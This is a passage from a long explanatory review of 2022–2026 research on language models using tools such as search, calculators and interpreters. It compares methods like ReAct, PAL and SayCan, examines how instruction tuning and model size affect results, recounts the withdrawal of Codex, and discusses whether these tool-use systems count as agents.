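| Flan-UL2-20B | 15.9 / 14.8 | 70.6 / 66.1 | 20.2 / 26.3 | could not do the task |

The best no-tool method scored higher than the best tool method in nine of the 15 cases, and in two of the other six it trailed by 0.3 points or less. This comparison favours tools, because on the factual questions it includes the best of five to eleven tool methods but the best of only three no-tool baselines. In a Google Research blog post, *Few-shot tool-use doesn’t really work (yet)*, Jacovi (2024) says the study found no improvement from tools in almost all settings.

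MuSiQue is the main exception. The best tool method was ahead by 2 to 5 points on three of the four models, and it kept its lead with every number of exemplars. These gains are small but too consistent to dismiss. Each MuSiQue question combines several facts, so a model is less likely to have learned all of them.

Flan-UL2's 6-point gain on GSM8K is much weaker evidence, because it came from one poor chain-of-thought result. Chain-of-thought prompting scored 7.2% with three exemplars, 27.2% with five and 26.2% with seven, while Inline, which used a calculator, scored about 26% with all three prompts. The choice of baseline matters even more here. With the Inline prompt and no calculator, Flan-UL2 averaged 4.3%, so comparing Inline only with that version would have shown a gain of 22 points.

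A model can answer StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions correctly even when the facts it relies on are false. One question was whether a woman was prime minister directly before or after Stanley Baldwin. Without tools, GPT-3 wrote that Margaret Thatcher came directly before him and Theresa May directly after, then correctly answered "no". Tools might therefore make such reasoning more accurate without raising the score.

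### Hard questions and wrong inputs

Jacovi and colleagues tested the expectation that tools help most with obscure subjects and difficult sums. They sorted the factual questions by the Wikipedia page views of the people and things in them, and the arithmetic questions by the size of their numbers. All the models did worse on rarer subjects, and searching didn't close the gap. Only Flan-UL2 did worse with larger numbers, and the calculator helped it more on the easier questions.

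The models used the tools in 73% to 80% of cases with the two forms of Self-Ask and in more than 90% with Inline and Check & Fix. Failures came more often from bad requests to the tools than from not using them. The researchers examined 50 wrong answers and traced about 60% of the search failures to a bad query, 10% to a bad search result and 30% to faulty reasoning after a correct search. About 80% of the calculator failures came from wrong inputs and 20% from later reasoning. A better search engine or calculator would therefore have fixed few of these failures.

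Methods that corrected a finished answer or step did better on factual questions than methods that searched while writing, but there was no clear difference with the calculator. The researchers suggest this is because text on the internet contains more examples of people setting out a calculation in advance than of people planning searches.

### What did the tools cost?

Tool use also made the models process much more text. Each time the software returns a result, it usually sends the exemplars back to the model as well. For Check & Fix, which calls the model again to check each step, Jacovi and colleagues estimate the number of prompt tokens as:

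t × (2n + k)

Here n is the length of a chain-of-thought prompt, t is the number of tool calls and k is the length of each tool output. A chain-of-thought prompt for the factual questions averaged 353 tokens. With that value for n and hypothetical values of t = 4 and k = 100, the total is 4 × (2 × 353 + 100) = 3,224 tokens.

For factual questions with Flan-PaLM-540B and five exemplars, Self-Ask used an average of 1,399 prompt tokens, Check & Fix 3,547 and RARR 4,729, or about 4, 10 and 13 times the amount without tools. Using a calculator could add far fewer tokens. Inline took 1,083, compared with 801 for the baseline. The researchers summarise the increase as 5 to 10 times for reading prompts and 2 to 5 times for generating text. The phrase "orders of magnitude" in their abstract is too strong for most of these figures. They note that software can reduce the computation needed to read the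 same prompt repeatedly.

Methods that used more tokens didn't generally score higher. Jacovi et al. conclude that training models to use tools looks more promising than showing them a few examples in the prompt.

### Five errors in earlier comparisons

Jacovi and colleagues describe five common mistakes in research on tool use, and the designs from 2022 provide examples of each:

- **Changing the method and the tool together.** IRCoT scored 14 points higher than the best combination of ReAct and voting on HotpotQA, but the two systems used different search tools as well as different models. The gap therefore can't show which way of deciding when to search is better.
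- **Forcing the no-tool baseline into the tool method's format.** Yao and colleagues made their chain-of-thought exemplars by deleting the actions and observations from ReAct's. Someone writing them from scratch might have explained the answers differently. It probably did little harm in this case, because they cite another paper's score of 28.9% for chain of thought on HotpotQA, close to their own 29.4%.
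- **Testing one model.** Karpas and colleagues rejected few-shot prompting for MRKL after trying it on J1-large. PAL later worked well with few-shot prompts on a larger model trained on code.
- **Using one prompt.** Ahn and colleagues ran SayCan's main robot tests with one set of 17 exemplars, so nobody knows how much another set would have changed the results. On ALFWorld, ReAct's score varied by 23 points with the choice and order of exemplars.
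- **Leaving out the cost.** Yao and colleagues compared their combinations of ReAct and voting by the number of chains of thought, which doesn't count the calls to the model in each ReAct run.

The study avoids most of these mistakes, but not the one about prompts. The researchers drew all three prompts for each method from the same eight questions and ran each prompt once. Check & Fix with Flan-PaLM-540B scored 76.0 on DROP with three exemplars, 73.6 with five and 45.0 with seven, so the prompt could affect the score far more than the tool.

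### Does the study apply to base models?

All four models were instruction-tuned. OpenAI lists text-davinci-003 under "InstructGPT models", and the "Flan" in the other three names refers to a form of instruction tuning. The researchers, like Yao and colleagues, call their tuned OpenAI model "GPT-3".

The study therefore provides no direct evidence about PaLM-540B or code-davinci-002. Tuning might increase the benefit of tools by making a model better at following a tool's format, or reduce it by improving the model's answers without tools. Jacovi and colleagues also warn that the test questions may have been in the models' training data, which would reduce the need for tools.

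IRCoT's results varied widely between studies. On MuSiQue, it raised the F1 score of the base model code-davinci-002 by 11 points. Jacovi and colleagues' version averaged 21.8 with Flan-PaLM-540B, compared with 33.4 for chain of thought. The models' different training is one possible reason, but IRCoT also worked well with the instruction-tuned Flan-T5. Differences in search seem the more likely cause. The original system collected up to 15 Wikipedia paragraphs per question, while Jacovi and colleagues added one Google result after each step.

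### Why did PAL gain when a calculator did not?

PAL beat chain of thought by 6.4 points on GSM8K, and by 38 points when the problems contained large numbers. Jacovi and colleagues found almost no benefit from a calculator on GSM8K with their three larger models. They grouped PAL with the Inline methods but never gave a model the Python interpreter, which is PAL's main tool.

A calculator evaluates one expression at a time. The model still has to copy each result into the next step and keep track of what it stands for. In a PAL program, the interpreter stores the intermediate values and carries them forward. Other results from 2022 fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues gained only 2.3 points by adding a calculator to chain of thought, compared with 8.5 points by having the model write programs.

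Jacovi and colleagues classed the calculations with the largest numbers in GSM8K and DROP as "hard", whereas PAL's biggest gain came on GSM-Hard, which uses much larger numbers.

Stronger baselines can't explain much of the disagreement, since on GSM8K they raised the best no-tool score by at most 1.5 points over chain of thought. The choice of models could matter more, because PAL's main results came from a base model trained heavily on code. Instruction tuning alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues found that programs also helped tuned models that could write code well. The two studies are compatible if the benefit comes from running a whole program and not just from exact arithmetic.

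### Can anyone still run the experiments?

Outsiders couldn't repeat the main ReAct and SayCan experiments even when the papers were published. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that PaLM was not openly accessible, so they published their ReAct prompts and added code for GPT-3. Ahn and colleagues released a version of SayCan for a simulated table, with GPT-3 as the language model and an object detector in place of the learned affordances. People can use that version to try the idea, but not to confirm the results from the kitchen.

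Researchers could at first use code-davinci-002, the model behind PAL, IRCoT and Code as Policies, for free. Some doubted that this would last. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (October 2022), for example, released the model's outputs in case free access ended.

OpenAI announced the end of its Codex models on 20 March 2023 and shut them down three days later. In an email that customers posted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, the company described Codex as a free limited beta and told users to move to GPT-3.5-Turbo. That model was a poor substitute for few-shot work because it required a chat format and, as one user in the thread pointed out, accepted only about 4,000 tokens, too few for their prompt of more than 5,000.

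After complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that researchers would keep their access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). AI Snake Oil reported that researchers had to apply through a form, that OpenAI decided whom to approve, and that access would last only "for a limited period of time". For a while, AI safety researchers and creative writers could also apply to use the model through an intermediary, according to a post titled *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*.

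The remaining research access to code-davinci-002 probably ended on 4 January 2024, which OpenAI's list gives as a second shutdown date without explanation. OpenAI still offers researchers up to $1,000 of credit, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, but only for publicly available models, which no longer include code-davinci-002. Microsoft, which also sold access to OpenAI's models, lists code-davinci-002 among the models to retire in *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

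AI Snake Oil counted 96 papers with "Codex" in their abstracts and called this a likely undercount. A researcher who gets a different score from a newer model can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) reports that its researchers had used code-davinci-002 in a previous paper, found that paper difficult to reproduce after the model was withdrawn, and turned to open models.

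With saved outputs, other people can rescore the answers, check the reasoning for mistakes or rerun the programs, but they can't try a new exemplar or a different baseline. The GPT-3 results in Jacovi and colleagues' study now have the same limitation, because OpenAI also shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024.

Models used in newer studies can become unavailable even faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that the provider had withdrawn ten of the 15 models originally named in the study. Four of the eight model variants in its main results were unavailable within about a month of the measurements.

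## Did the results depend on pretraining, size or instruction tuning?

The results depended heavily on the model, but few experiments show which property mattered. The evidence is strongest for pretraining, especially on code, and for size, which mattered up to a point that varied with the design. Instruction-tuned models sometimes did better than base models and sometimes worse.

A clean test of instruction tuning would run a base model and its tuned version in the same loop with the same exemplars. Researchers in 2022 mostly compared whichever models they had, so the models usually differed in more than instruction tuning.

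| Test | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan, plans | PaLM-540B, 84% | FLAN-137B, 70% | Size and pretraining data |
| SayCan, execution | PaLM-540B, 74% | FLAN-137B, 61% | Size and pretraining data |
| ReAct, ALFWorld | PaLM-540B, 70.9% | text-davinci-002, 78.4% | Developer and pretraining data |
| ReAct, HotpotQA | PaLM-540B, 29.4% | text-davinci-002, 30.8% | Developer and pretraining data |
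| RoboCodeGen | code-davinci-002, 95% | InstructGPT 175B, 84% | Possibly the amount of code in pretraining |
| PAL, GSM8K | code-davinci-002, 72.0% | text-davinci-003, slightly lower | Possibly more than the tuning |

### Why did SayCan do worse with FLAN?

PaLM planned 14 more of the 101 instructions correctly than FLAN did. Most of that lead came from single-skill requests, long tasks and requests with abstract verbs. FLAN planned only 10 of the 15 single-skill requests correctly. Some of these requests were worded unusually, such as "park at the table". On the 15 instructions that spelled out the steps, FLAN planned all 15 correctly and PaLM planned 14. FLAN may therefore have mainly had trouble identifying which skills a loosely worded request called for.

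Ahn and colleagues write that PaLM cut errors by half. Planning failures did fall by about half, from 30% to 16%, but execution failures fell by only a third, from 39% to 26%.

PaLM-540B has about four times as many parameters as FLAN, but size can't be the whole explanation. Ahn and colleagues also tested four models with the free-text version of the planner, which doesn't use affordances.

| Model | Free text matched to skills | Full SayCan |
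|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | 74% | 84% |
| PaLM-62B | 72% | not tested |
| PaLM-8B | 38% | not tested |
| FLAN-137B | 43% | 70% |

FLAN scored 29 points below PaLM-62B, a model less than half its size, so size doesn't explain the gap, which leaves pretraining and tuning. Ahn and colleagues suspect that PaLM's training data made the difference. But they didn't test the base model that Google had tuned to make FLAN, so their results don't show whether tuning helped FLAN, hurt it or made no difference.

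That base model was a version of LaMDA, an earlier Google model. With chain-of-thought prompting, LaMDA-137B solved 17.1% of the word problems in GSM8K and PaLM-540B solved 56.9%, according to results that Gao and colleagues collected from other papers. The gap makes it plausible that FLAN started from a weaker model, although school mathematics is a different task from household planning.

The choice of model mattered less in the full system, where PaLM-540B led FLAN by 14 points, than with free text, where it led by 31. FLAN planned none of the 15 long tasks correctly with free text, but 7 in the full system. The fixed list and the affordances rule out many mistakes, and a weaker planner gains more from this because it makes more of them.

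### Did tuning help ReAct?

With ReAct, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 did better than PaLM-540B on both ALFWorld and HotpotQA. It won 105 of 134 ALFWorld games, compared with 95 for PaLM, and answered 154 of 500 HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 147. The HotpotQA difference is well within chance, and the ALFWorld difference could be chance too.

However, the ALFWorld comparison favoured PaLM, because Yao and colleagues tested both PaLM and text-davinci-002 with whichever of six sets of exemplars had worked best for PaLM. PaLM scored 70.9% with that set but averaged 57% across all six, so the tuned model's real advantage may have been larger than 7.5 points.

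Yao and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason, but pretraining is at least as plausible. Text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, which had been trained on code, and ALFWorld's commands have a fixed syntax much like that of function calls. Yao and colleagues don't report a run with code-davinci-002, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

They also don't report an action-only run with text-davinci-002, so the results don't show whether tuning made the thoughts more useful or just made the model better at the game. Bhambri and colleagues later found that thoughts lowered the success rates of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned for conversation. A gain from one kind of tuning may therefore not carry over to another.

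### How much did pretraining on code matter?

PAL comes closest to a controlled comparison, because Gao and colleagues tested both PAL and chain of thought on GSM8K, using code-davinci-002 and three instruction-tuned OpenAI models.

| Model | Training | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | Instruction-tuned, weak at writing code | Chain of thought |
| text-davinci-002 | Instruction-tuned from code-davinci-002 | PAL |
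| text-davinci-003 | Instruction-tuned, a later model | PAL, almost as accurate as on code-davinci-002 |
| code-davinci-002 | Base model, text and code | PAL |

Coding ability, not instruction tuning, predicts which method worked better for a model. Programs helped the base model and the two tuned models that were good at code, but hurt the tuned model that wasn't.

Gao and colleagues conclude that PAL also works with models trained mainly on natural language, provided they can code well enough. But text-davinci-002 hardly fits that description, because OpenAI made it from a code model. A safer conclusion is that PAL still works after a code model is tuned to follow instructions.

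"PAL: Program-aided Language Models" also tested two weaker code models, code-cushman-001 and code-davinci-001. PAL improved on chain of thought by a similar proportion with each model, but the gain in percentage points was smaller for the weaker models because they solved fewer problems to begin with.

Code-davinci-002 had more code in its pretraining than PaLM-540B, but it had no clear advantage when both base models reasoned in words. On the seven sets of word problems for which Gao and colleagues give chain-of-thought scores, code-davinci-002 was ahead on three and PaLM on four. With PAL, code-davinci-002 beat PaLM's chain-of-thought score on all seven, though by less than a point on three. Pretraining on code seems to have helped mainly by letting the model write programs for an interpreter to run.

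Pretraining on mathematics raised GSM8K scores less. Google created Minerva by training PaLM further on 164 billion tokens of mathematical content. With chain of thought, the 540-billion-parameter version solved 58.8% of the problems, compared with 56.9% for PaLM. Calculation mistakes were still one of its two most common types of error, and an interpreter prevents those without any training.

Robot programming shows a similar pattern. On the 37 problems that Liang and colleagues wrote for RoboCodeGen, code-davinci-002 solved four more than the tuned InstructGPT model when both used hierarchical generation, and five more when neither did.

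Liang and colleagues describe the tuned model only as InstructGPT with 175 billion parameters and as one of "the two davinci models". If it was text-davinci-002, they compared a base model with its own tuned version, and tuning slightly reduced the score. If it was text-davinci-001, the difference in code pretraining could explain the result.

Singh and colleagues' ProgPrompt also did better with Codex than with the original GPT-3. GPT-3 was trained on far less code, but its prompt also had room for fewer example programs.

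Ahn and colleagues attribute SayCan's ability to handle requests in other languages to the many languages in PaLM's training data. They gave SayCan three requests in English and then in Chinese, French and Spanish. Although the exemplars were in English, PaLM planned eight of the nine translated requests correctly, failing only on a French request for help cleaning up a spilled coke.

### How large did the model have to be?

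Whether pretraining, size or instruction tuning mattered depended on what the model had to do in the loop. In SayCan's free-text test, PaLM-62B planned almost as well as PaLM-540B overall and slightly better on long tasks, with 11 correct plans out of 15 against 9. PaLM-8B did much worse, planning only 3 of the 15 single-skill requests correctly.

Yao and colleagues prompted the three sizes of PaLM on HotpotQA in four ways: direct answers, chain of thought, actions only and ReAct. ReAct was the worst of the four methods on the two smaller models, which have 8 billion and 62 billion parameters. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

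The two tasks' different demands probably explain this. A SayCan plan is a short list of everyday steps. In a ReAct run on HotpotQA, the model must choose a search, read the result, identify what is missing and select the next step, all in the right format. A mistake at any point can spoil the answer. Ahn and colleagues expected the gap between PaLM-62B and PaLM-540B to widen on harder problems.

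Hierarchical generation, in which the model writes missing functions, also required a capable model. On RoboCodeGen, it helped the smaller Codex model and a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters solve only one more problem each. It helped most with instructions that needed longer or more deeply layered code than the exemplars, but only on the two larger models.

Neither of Liang and colleagues' model pairs isolates the effect of size, though they present these results as evidence that performance improves with it. They list the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 base model and the instruction-tuned InstructGPT 175B as one family, so the rise from 2 problems to 31 combines changes in size and instruction tuning. For the two Codex models, they say only that davinci is larger and better, because OpenAI hadn't published the sizes.

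### Fine-tuning small models on successful runs

Small models could learn to use ReAct through fine-tuning, but not from a prompt. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 runs in which ReAct had reached the right answer and fine-tuned PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B on the thoughts, actions and observations from those runs. They did the same for the other three methods, using each method's own successful outputs.

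After fine-tuning, ReAct went from the worst of the four methods to the best. With ReAct, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat all four methods of prompting the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat all four methods of prompting PaLM-540B.

The training data took little human effort. People wrote only six exemplars, the prompted model produced the runs, and software kept those with the right final answer. If PaLM-540B generated them at its usual success rate of 27.4%, it would have needed about 11,000 questions to get 3,000 successes. Some of those successes must have been flawed, including about 180 ReAct runs and 420 chains of thought if hallucinations were as common as Yao and colleagues found in correct answers.

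The methods also responded differently to longer training. Yao and colleagues trained the ReAct and action-only models for 4,000 steps with 64 examples per step, or about 85 passes over the data. Models trained on direct answers or chains of thought soon got worse, so the researchers stopped training them after 2,000 steps on PaLM-8B and 1,000 on PaLM-62B.

Yao and colleagues think this is because training on answers teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, while training on actions teaches it to find facts on Wikipedia. A memorised founding date helps with one question, but a model that has learned to look up the date on a magazine's page can do the same for many others. Models fine-tuned only on actions also did much better than those fine-tuned on direct answers or chains of thought, which supports this explanation.

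This training was not instruction tuning, because the models learned one task in one format, with the same three Wikipedia actions. The experiment doesn't show whether they could have used a different set of tools. A model with general instruction tuning, by contrast, may never have seen a tool-use loop. Dividing models only into base and tuned hides this difference, which matters because later developers trained models on tool use itself.

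### Why did developers start training models to use tools?

Few-shot prompting had practical drawbacks that training could reduce. The examples took up some of the limited space in every prompt, whereas the models that Yao and colleagues fine-tuned needed only the question, which left room for longer runs. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which matters because a loop may call the model many times for one task.

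The results gave developers another reason to train models to use tools. ReAct alone did no better than chain of thought on HotpotQA, and Yao and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning on more human-written data might be a better way to use ReAct. They also suggested training on many tasks at once and adding reinforcement learning. Tool use suits reinforcement learning because software can often check the outcome, such as a final answer or the state of a game, and use the result as the reward. Jacovi and colleagues also favoured training because of their results.

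In products, instruction-tuned models work better than base models because users type requests without exemplars and developers wanted to add a tool by describing it. But general instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will write a tool call that software can parse, a problem that OpenAI's function calling addressed.

Prompting's one remaining advantage was that a prompt takes only minutes to change. A researcher with a new robot or database can write a few examples and try them the same day, while training requires data, computing power and access to the model's weights.

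### Open models with both versions available

In 2023, Meta released Llama 2 to outside researchers as a large base model and a tuned version of it. In *Lemur*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2023) tried to make the 70-billion-parameter base model a better foundation for agents. They argued that an agent needs to be good at both language and code, and that open models were usually good at only one.

The Lemur researchers made a new base model, Lemur-70B, by continuing the pretraining of an existing model on 90 billion tokens, with ten parts code to one part text. Almost three quarters of the total was Python. They concentrated on scripting languages because an agent can run such code immediately and change it easily. They then tuned this model on about 300,000 examples of conversations, reasoning and programming to make Lemur-70B-Chat.

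The extra pretraining raised the average score on eight text and code benchmarks from 43.6 to 47.9. On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, the score rose from 11.3 to 30.7. But the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.9 to 64.5.

Xu and colleagues also tested three base models alongside their tuned versions. Each cell in the table lists the base model's score first. BBH is a set of reasoning tasks, and HumanEval is a set of programming problems Liang and colleagues also used.

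| Model | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 56.8 / 48.7 | 51.2 / 38.9 | 30.5 / 31.1 | 43.6 / 40.2 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 32.7 / 41.0 | 42.2 / 37.1 | 48.8 / 41.5 | 46.0 / 45.6 |
| Lemur-70B | 54.9 / 66.3 | 51.6 / 61.9 | 35.4 / 61.0 | 47.9 / 55.0 |

Instruction tuning lowered Llama 2's average, hardly changed CodeLlama's and raised Lemur's by 7 points. The content of the tuning data probably explains much of this. Lemur's data included worked reasoning from GPT-4 and tens of thousands of programming tasks, which resemble what these benchmarks test. A finding that instruction tuning helps or hurts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the examples were.

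These benchmarks don't involve a tool-use loop. In their main agent tests, Xu and colleagues used only tuned models.

| Model | Reasoning with Python or Wikipedia | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 20.25% | 21.64% | 1.72% |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 14.87% | 37.31% | 4.06% |
| Lemur-70B-Chat | 31.65% | 59.70% | 5.30% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.71% | 41.79% | 7.38% |
| GPT-4 | 66.77% | 84.33% | 10.59% |

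Llama-2-70B-Chat did better than CodeLlama when the tools were simple, and CodeLlama did better when there were many possible actions. Xu and colleagues conclude that skill at code matters more as the number of possible actions grows. The two models also differ in size and tuning, so the comparison is weak evidence for this. Lemur's lead over Llama-2-70B-Chat is hard to interpret for the same reason, because Lemur had both extra pretraining and different tuning data. Tuning the original Llama-2-70B on Lemur's 300,000 examples would have shown how much the extra pretraining contributed.

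Some failures look like side effects of tuning. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct solved 41.5% of HumanEval's problems in the standard test, but only 2.22% of a subset when it had to work in a loop and respond to error messages. Xu and colleagues say it had overfitted to a marker for Python code, so the software couldn't parse its output. In a database task, the model followed advice in the instructions to list the tables first, even though the prompt already described them.

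They also found that models did better when the action format resembled what they had seen in pretraining. On WebArena, models performed better when they wrote each action as a Python function call than when they used the benchmark's own command format. Software converted the calls into the same commands, so the available actions didn't change.

The 2022 base models compare well with these tuned ones. On RoboCodeGen, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo each solved 31 of 37 problems (83.78%) in Xu and colleagues' tests, while code-davinci-002 solved 35 in Liang and colleagues' earlier tests. On ALFWorld, PaLM-540B averaged 57% with ReAct, compared with 41.79% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The prompts and rules for interaction differed between the studies, so these figures can't be used to rank the models, but they suggest that a model didn't need instruction tuning to score well in a loop.

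### Would a newer base model settle the question?

There is little direct evidence on instruction tuning. None of the studies compared above ran a recent base model and its tuned version through the same tool-use loop, so their results can't show how much today's tool use depends on tuning.

Such a test would also answer a slightly different question from the one the 2022 experiments raised. PaLM and code-davinci-002 were trained on few, if any, records of language models using tools, because hardly any existed. People have since published prompts, agent software and agent logs, and a newer base model's pretraining data may include many of them. If that model uses tools well after a few exemplars, it could be reproducing a format from its pretraining data instead of learning a new one from the prompt.

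Some developers now add such material deliberately. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025), for example, describes training on agent data before the usual tuning stage. After that training, a model may still count as a base model because it has only learned to predict text, but some of that text shows the behaviour researchers want to test.

Lemur would be a reasonable place to start testing the effect of tuning, because Xu and colleagues released both the base and the tuned model. Researchers could give both models the same ReAct exemplars, repeat the runs with several sets of exemplars, and count unparseable actions separately from bad decisions. They would also need to test the tuned model with written instructions alone, since a prompt designed for a base model may not show what tuning adds.

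## Were these systems agents?

ReAct, SayCan and Code as Policies were agents in a limited sense. They chose actions to suit their circumstances and worked towards a stated goal, but someone had to put that goal in the prompt, and it lasted no longer than the prompt did. People use the word "agent" for systems with any of four properties, which don't always come together:

- choosing actions on the basis of observations
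- pursuing a goal over several steps
- recovering when a step fails
- keeping the same goals from one prompt to the next

### Where the properties came from

The table shows which part of the system supplied each property, using one case from each design. It leaves out persistent goals, which none of the designs had.

| Design and case | Choice of actions | Pursuit of a goal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
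| MRKL, a sum in words | A trained router, from the question alone | Hardly any, since one call to the calculator is enough | None described |
| PAL, the bakery's loaves | The model, from the question alone | The interpreter, which runs the steps the model wrote | None |
| ReAct, a household game | The model, after each reply from the game | The model, with a plan much like the exemplars' | The model, unreliably |
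| SayCan, a spilled drink | The model's scores and the affordances | The model, with a list of earlier steps that the software keeps | None |
| Code as Policies, moving a block past a bowl | The model's program, from measured positions | A loop in the program | The same loop, which measures again on each pass |

Of these systems, ReAct depended most on its exemplars, which showed it how to plan and how to respond to a failed search. It was still weak at recovering from failed searches, and some runs got stuck in loops. In Code as Policies, the robot's retry loop came from the model's pretraining rather than the exemplars. SayCan's affordances came from separate robot training, and its language model still ended some long tasks too early.

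The goal was part of the text that the model continued. Yao and colleagues note that a person can correct a ReAct system during a run by editing one of its thoughts, because the model then continues from the edited version. When the software starts a new prompt, nothing from the old task remains unless the software copies it over, as it could with earlier instructions in Code as Policies.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) similarly divides newer agents into the model, general software such as file access, and software built for one environment. It suggests that stronger models may increasingly work out their own procedures for a task, leaving developers less to supply.

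### How can a text predictor act like an agent?

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model trained only on text can learn to represent the people who write it. The argument, extended to tool use, goes like this:

1. People usually write for a purpose, and their words depend on what they believe and want.
2. A model predicts the next words better if it infers those beliefs and aims from the text so far.
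3. Whatever the model has inferred affects the text it generates.
4. A prompt can therefore get the model to write as a particular kind of author would.
5. If software carries out the actions in that text and returns the results, the whole system acts much as that author might.

The tool-use loop adds the last step. Andreas describes the earlier ones with a simple model of how text comes about. An author has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I and writes an utterance U. The probability of a piece of text is then a sum over all the possible authors and intentions behind it:

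p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

The language model is trained only on the text, U. But if a text begins in a way that only some authors would write, its author is more likely to share their beliefs and aims, which changes what should come next.

Andreas tested this with an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and a third believed both sets, even where they conflicted. He trained a small language model on the articles without telling it who wrote which. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the model's internal state partway through an article. When he set the internal state to the average for the first type, the model wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

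Andreas says the model as a whole is clearly not an agent, because it has no consistent view of its toy world and its articles contradict one another. It behaves like a particular author only when something in its state or its prompt selects one.

He finds similar effects in larger models. In one experiment by other researchers, models truthfully answered about 38% of a set of misleading questions when given an ordinary prompt. They truthfully answered 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor, and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the questions, so the change came from the kind of author the model was imitating.

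The writer janus made a related argument in 2022, calling such a model a simulator and comparing it to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a hunting animal and a falling rock, but they have no goals of their own. Likewise, a model can write a villain's plan and then the villain's downfall, because both fit the story. In pretraining, the model predicts text that already exists and isn't rewarded for the effects of its output. According to janus, it therefore has no direct incentive to influence the world or to protect the characters it simulates. A good enough predictor could simulate agents with any goals, including opposite ones.

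### Copying a pattern or pursuing a goal?

An exemplar contains a complete solution, so a model that repeats its steps with new names can look purposeful without representing the goal. One test is to change the task so that the copied steps no longer work. The instruction-tuned GPT-3.5-Instruct failed such a test in Bhambri and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, when its exemplars included a heating step that the task didn't need and that a system pursuing the goal would have left out.

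The loop in Code as Policies is also evidence for agency, because the model didn't copy it from the prompt and the loop's condition correctly expressed the goal. Drawing on programs from pretraining is still imitation, but it is much more flexible than repeating an exemplar.

Andreas describes his experiments as showing narrow aspects of belief and intention, and accepts that someone might yet explain the predictions without them. Most of the sample text in his paper comes from an instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-002. He also lists abilities that a robust agent needs and that language models of the time lacked, including forming long-term memories, solving planning problems and handling continuous perception and control. Writing out intermediate steps helps with planning, but it uses up prompt space that could otherwise describe the agent and its situation.

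If a robot throws away the wrong object, the immediate effect is the same whether it was copying or pursuing a goal. The difference matters in unfamiliar situations, where a system that copies will probably get stuck or do something irrelevant, while one that pursues a goal may find another way to reach it. A prompted system that only copies would therefore be less useful, but also less likely to get around an obstacle people had put in its way.

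### Could such a system do enough to matter?

A short program and a few examples can clearly turn a text predictor into a system that acts. Researchers disagree about whether a base model used this way would be competent or persistent enough to matter.

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They tested six open base models in tool-use loops on 500 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The best model solved 39% of the tasks, averaged over repeated attempts. The table compares two of the base models with their post-trained versions, which had further training such as instruction tuning. All figures are percentages.

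| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B, base | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Tested its changes | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Revised the code after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submitted its work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |

The base models usually tested their work, but they were much less likely than the post-trained versions to respond to a failed test or to submit a solution. They were also inconsistent. The MiMo base model solved 59% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 16% in all eight. Because the post-trained models ran in different software, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their training.

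The base models also had some help. Each run began with three steps from an instruction-tuned model's attempt at the same task. Qin and colleagues checked that these steps didn't reveal the solution, but the steps could point to relevant files. The software also gave hints if a model tried to submit without editing anything or kept repeating an action. The text format made a large difference too. In a test on 100 tasks, the Qwen model solved 33% with a mixture of Markdown and XML tags, but only 4% when everything had to be in JSON, a stricter data format.

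Some of this ability may come from agent records in the pretraining data. Qin and colleagues tested one of their own models during pretraining, and it solved 10% of the tasks before they added such records and 27% after the stage that added them. They also began training on longer texts in that stage, so the records may not explain the whole increase. Still, 10% is well above zero for a model that had not yet trained on agent records, although its data already included examples of following instructions.

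Other researchers are less impressed by base models. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) starts from the view that they can't yet reliably complete coding tasks. It therefore takes the earlier steps from another system's successful run and tests the base model only at the step that decides the outcome. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose base models lack robust agent skills, and that later training suffers because it has to teach those skills and good behaviour at the same time.

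The best recent base models can complete some substantial tasks, but not dependably. Persistence seems easier to add than competence. A program can save the goal and a record of progress in a file and put both in every new prompt. The system would then keep its goal indefinitely, even though the model itself would have none. This wouldn't make the system better at the task, and errors in the saved record could build up.

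### Can powerful models remain predictors?

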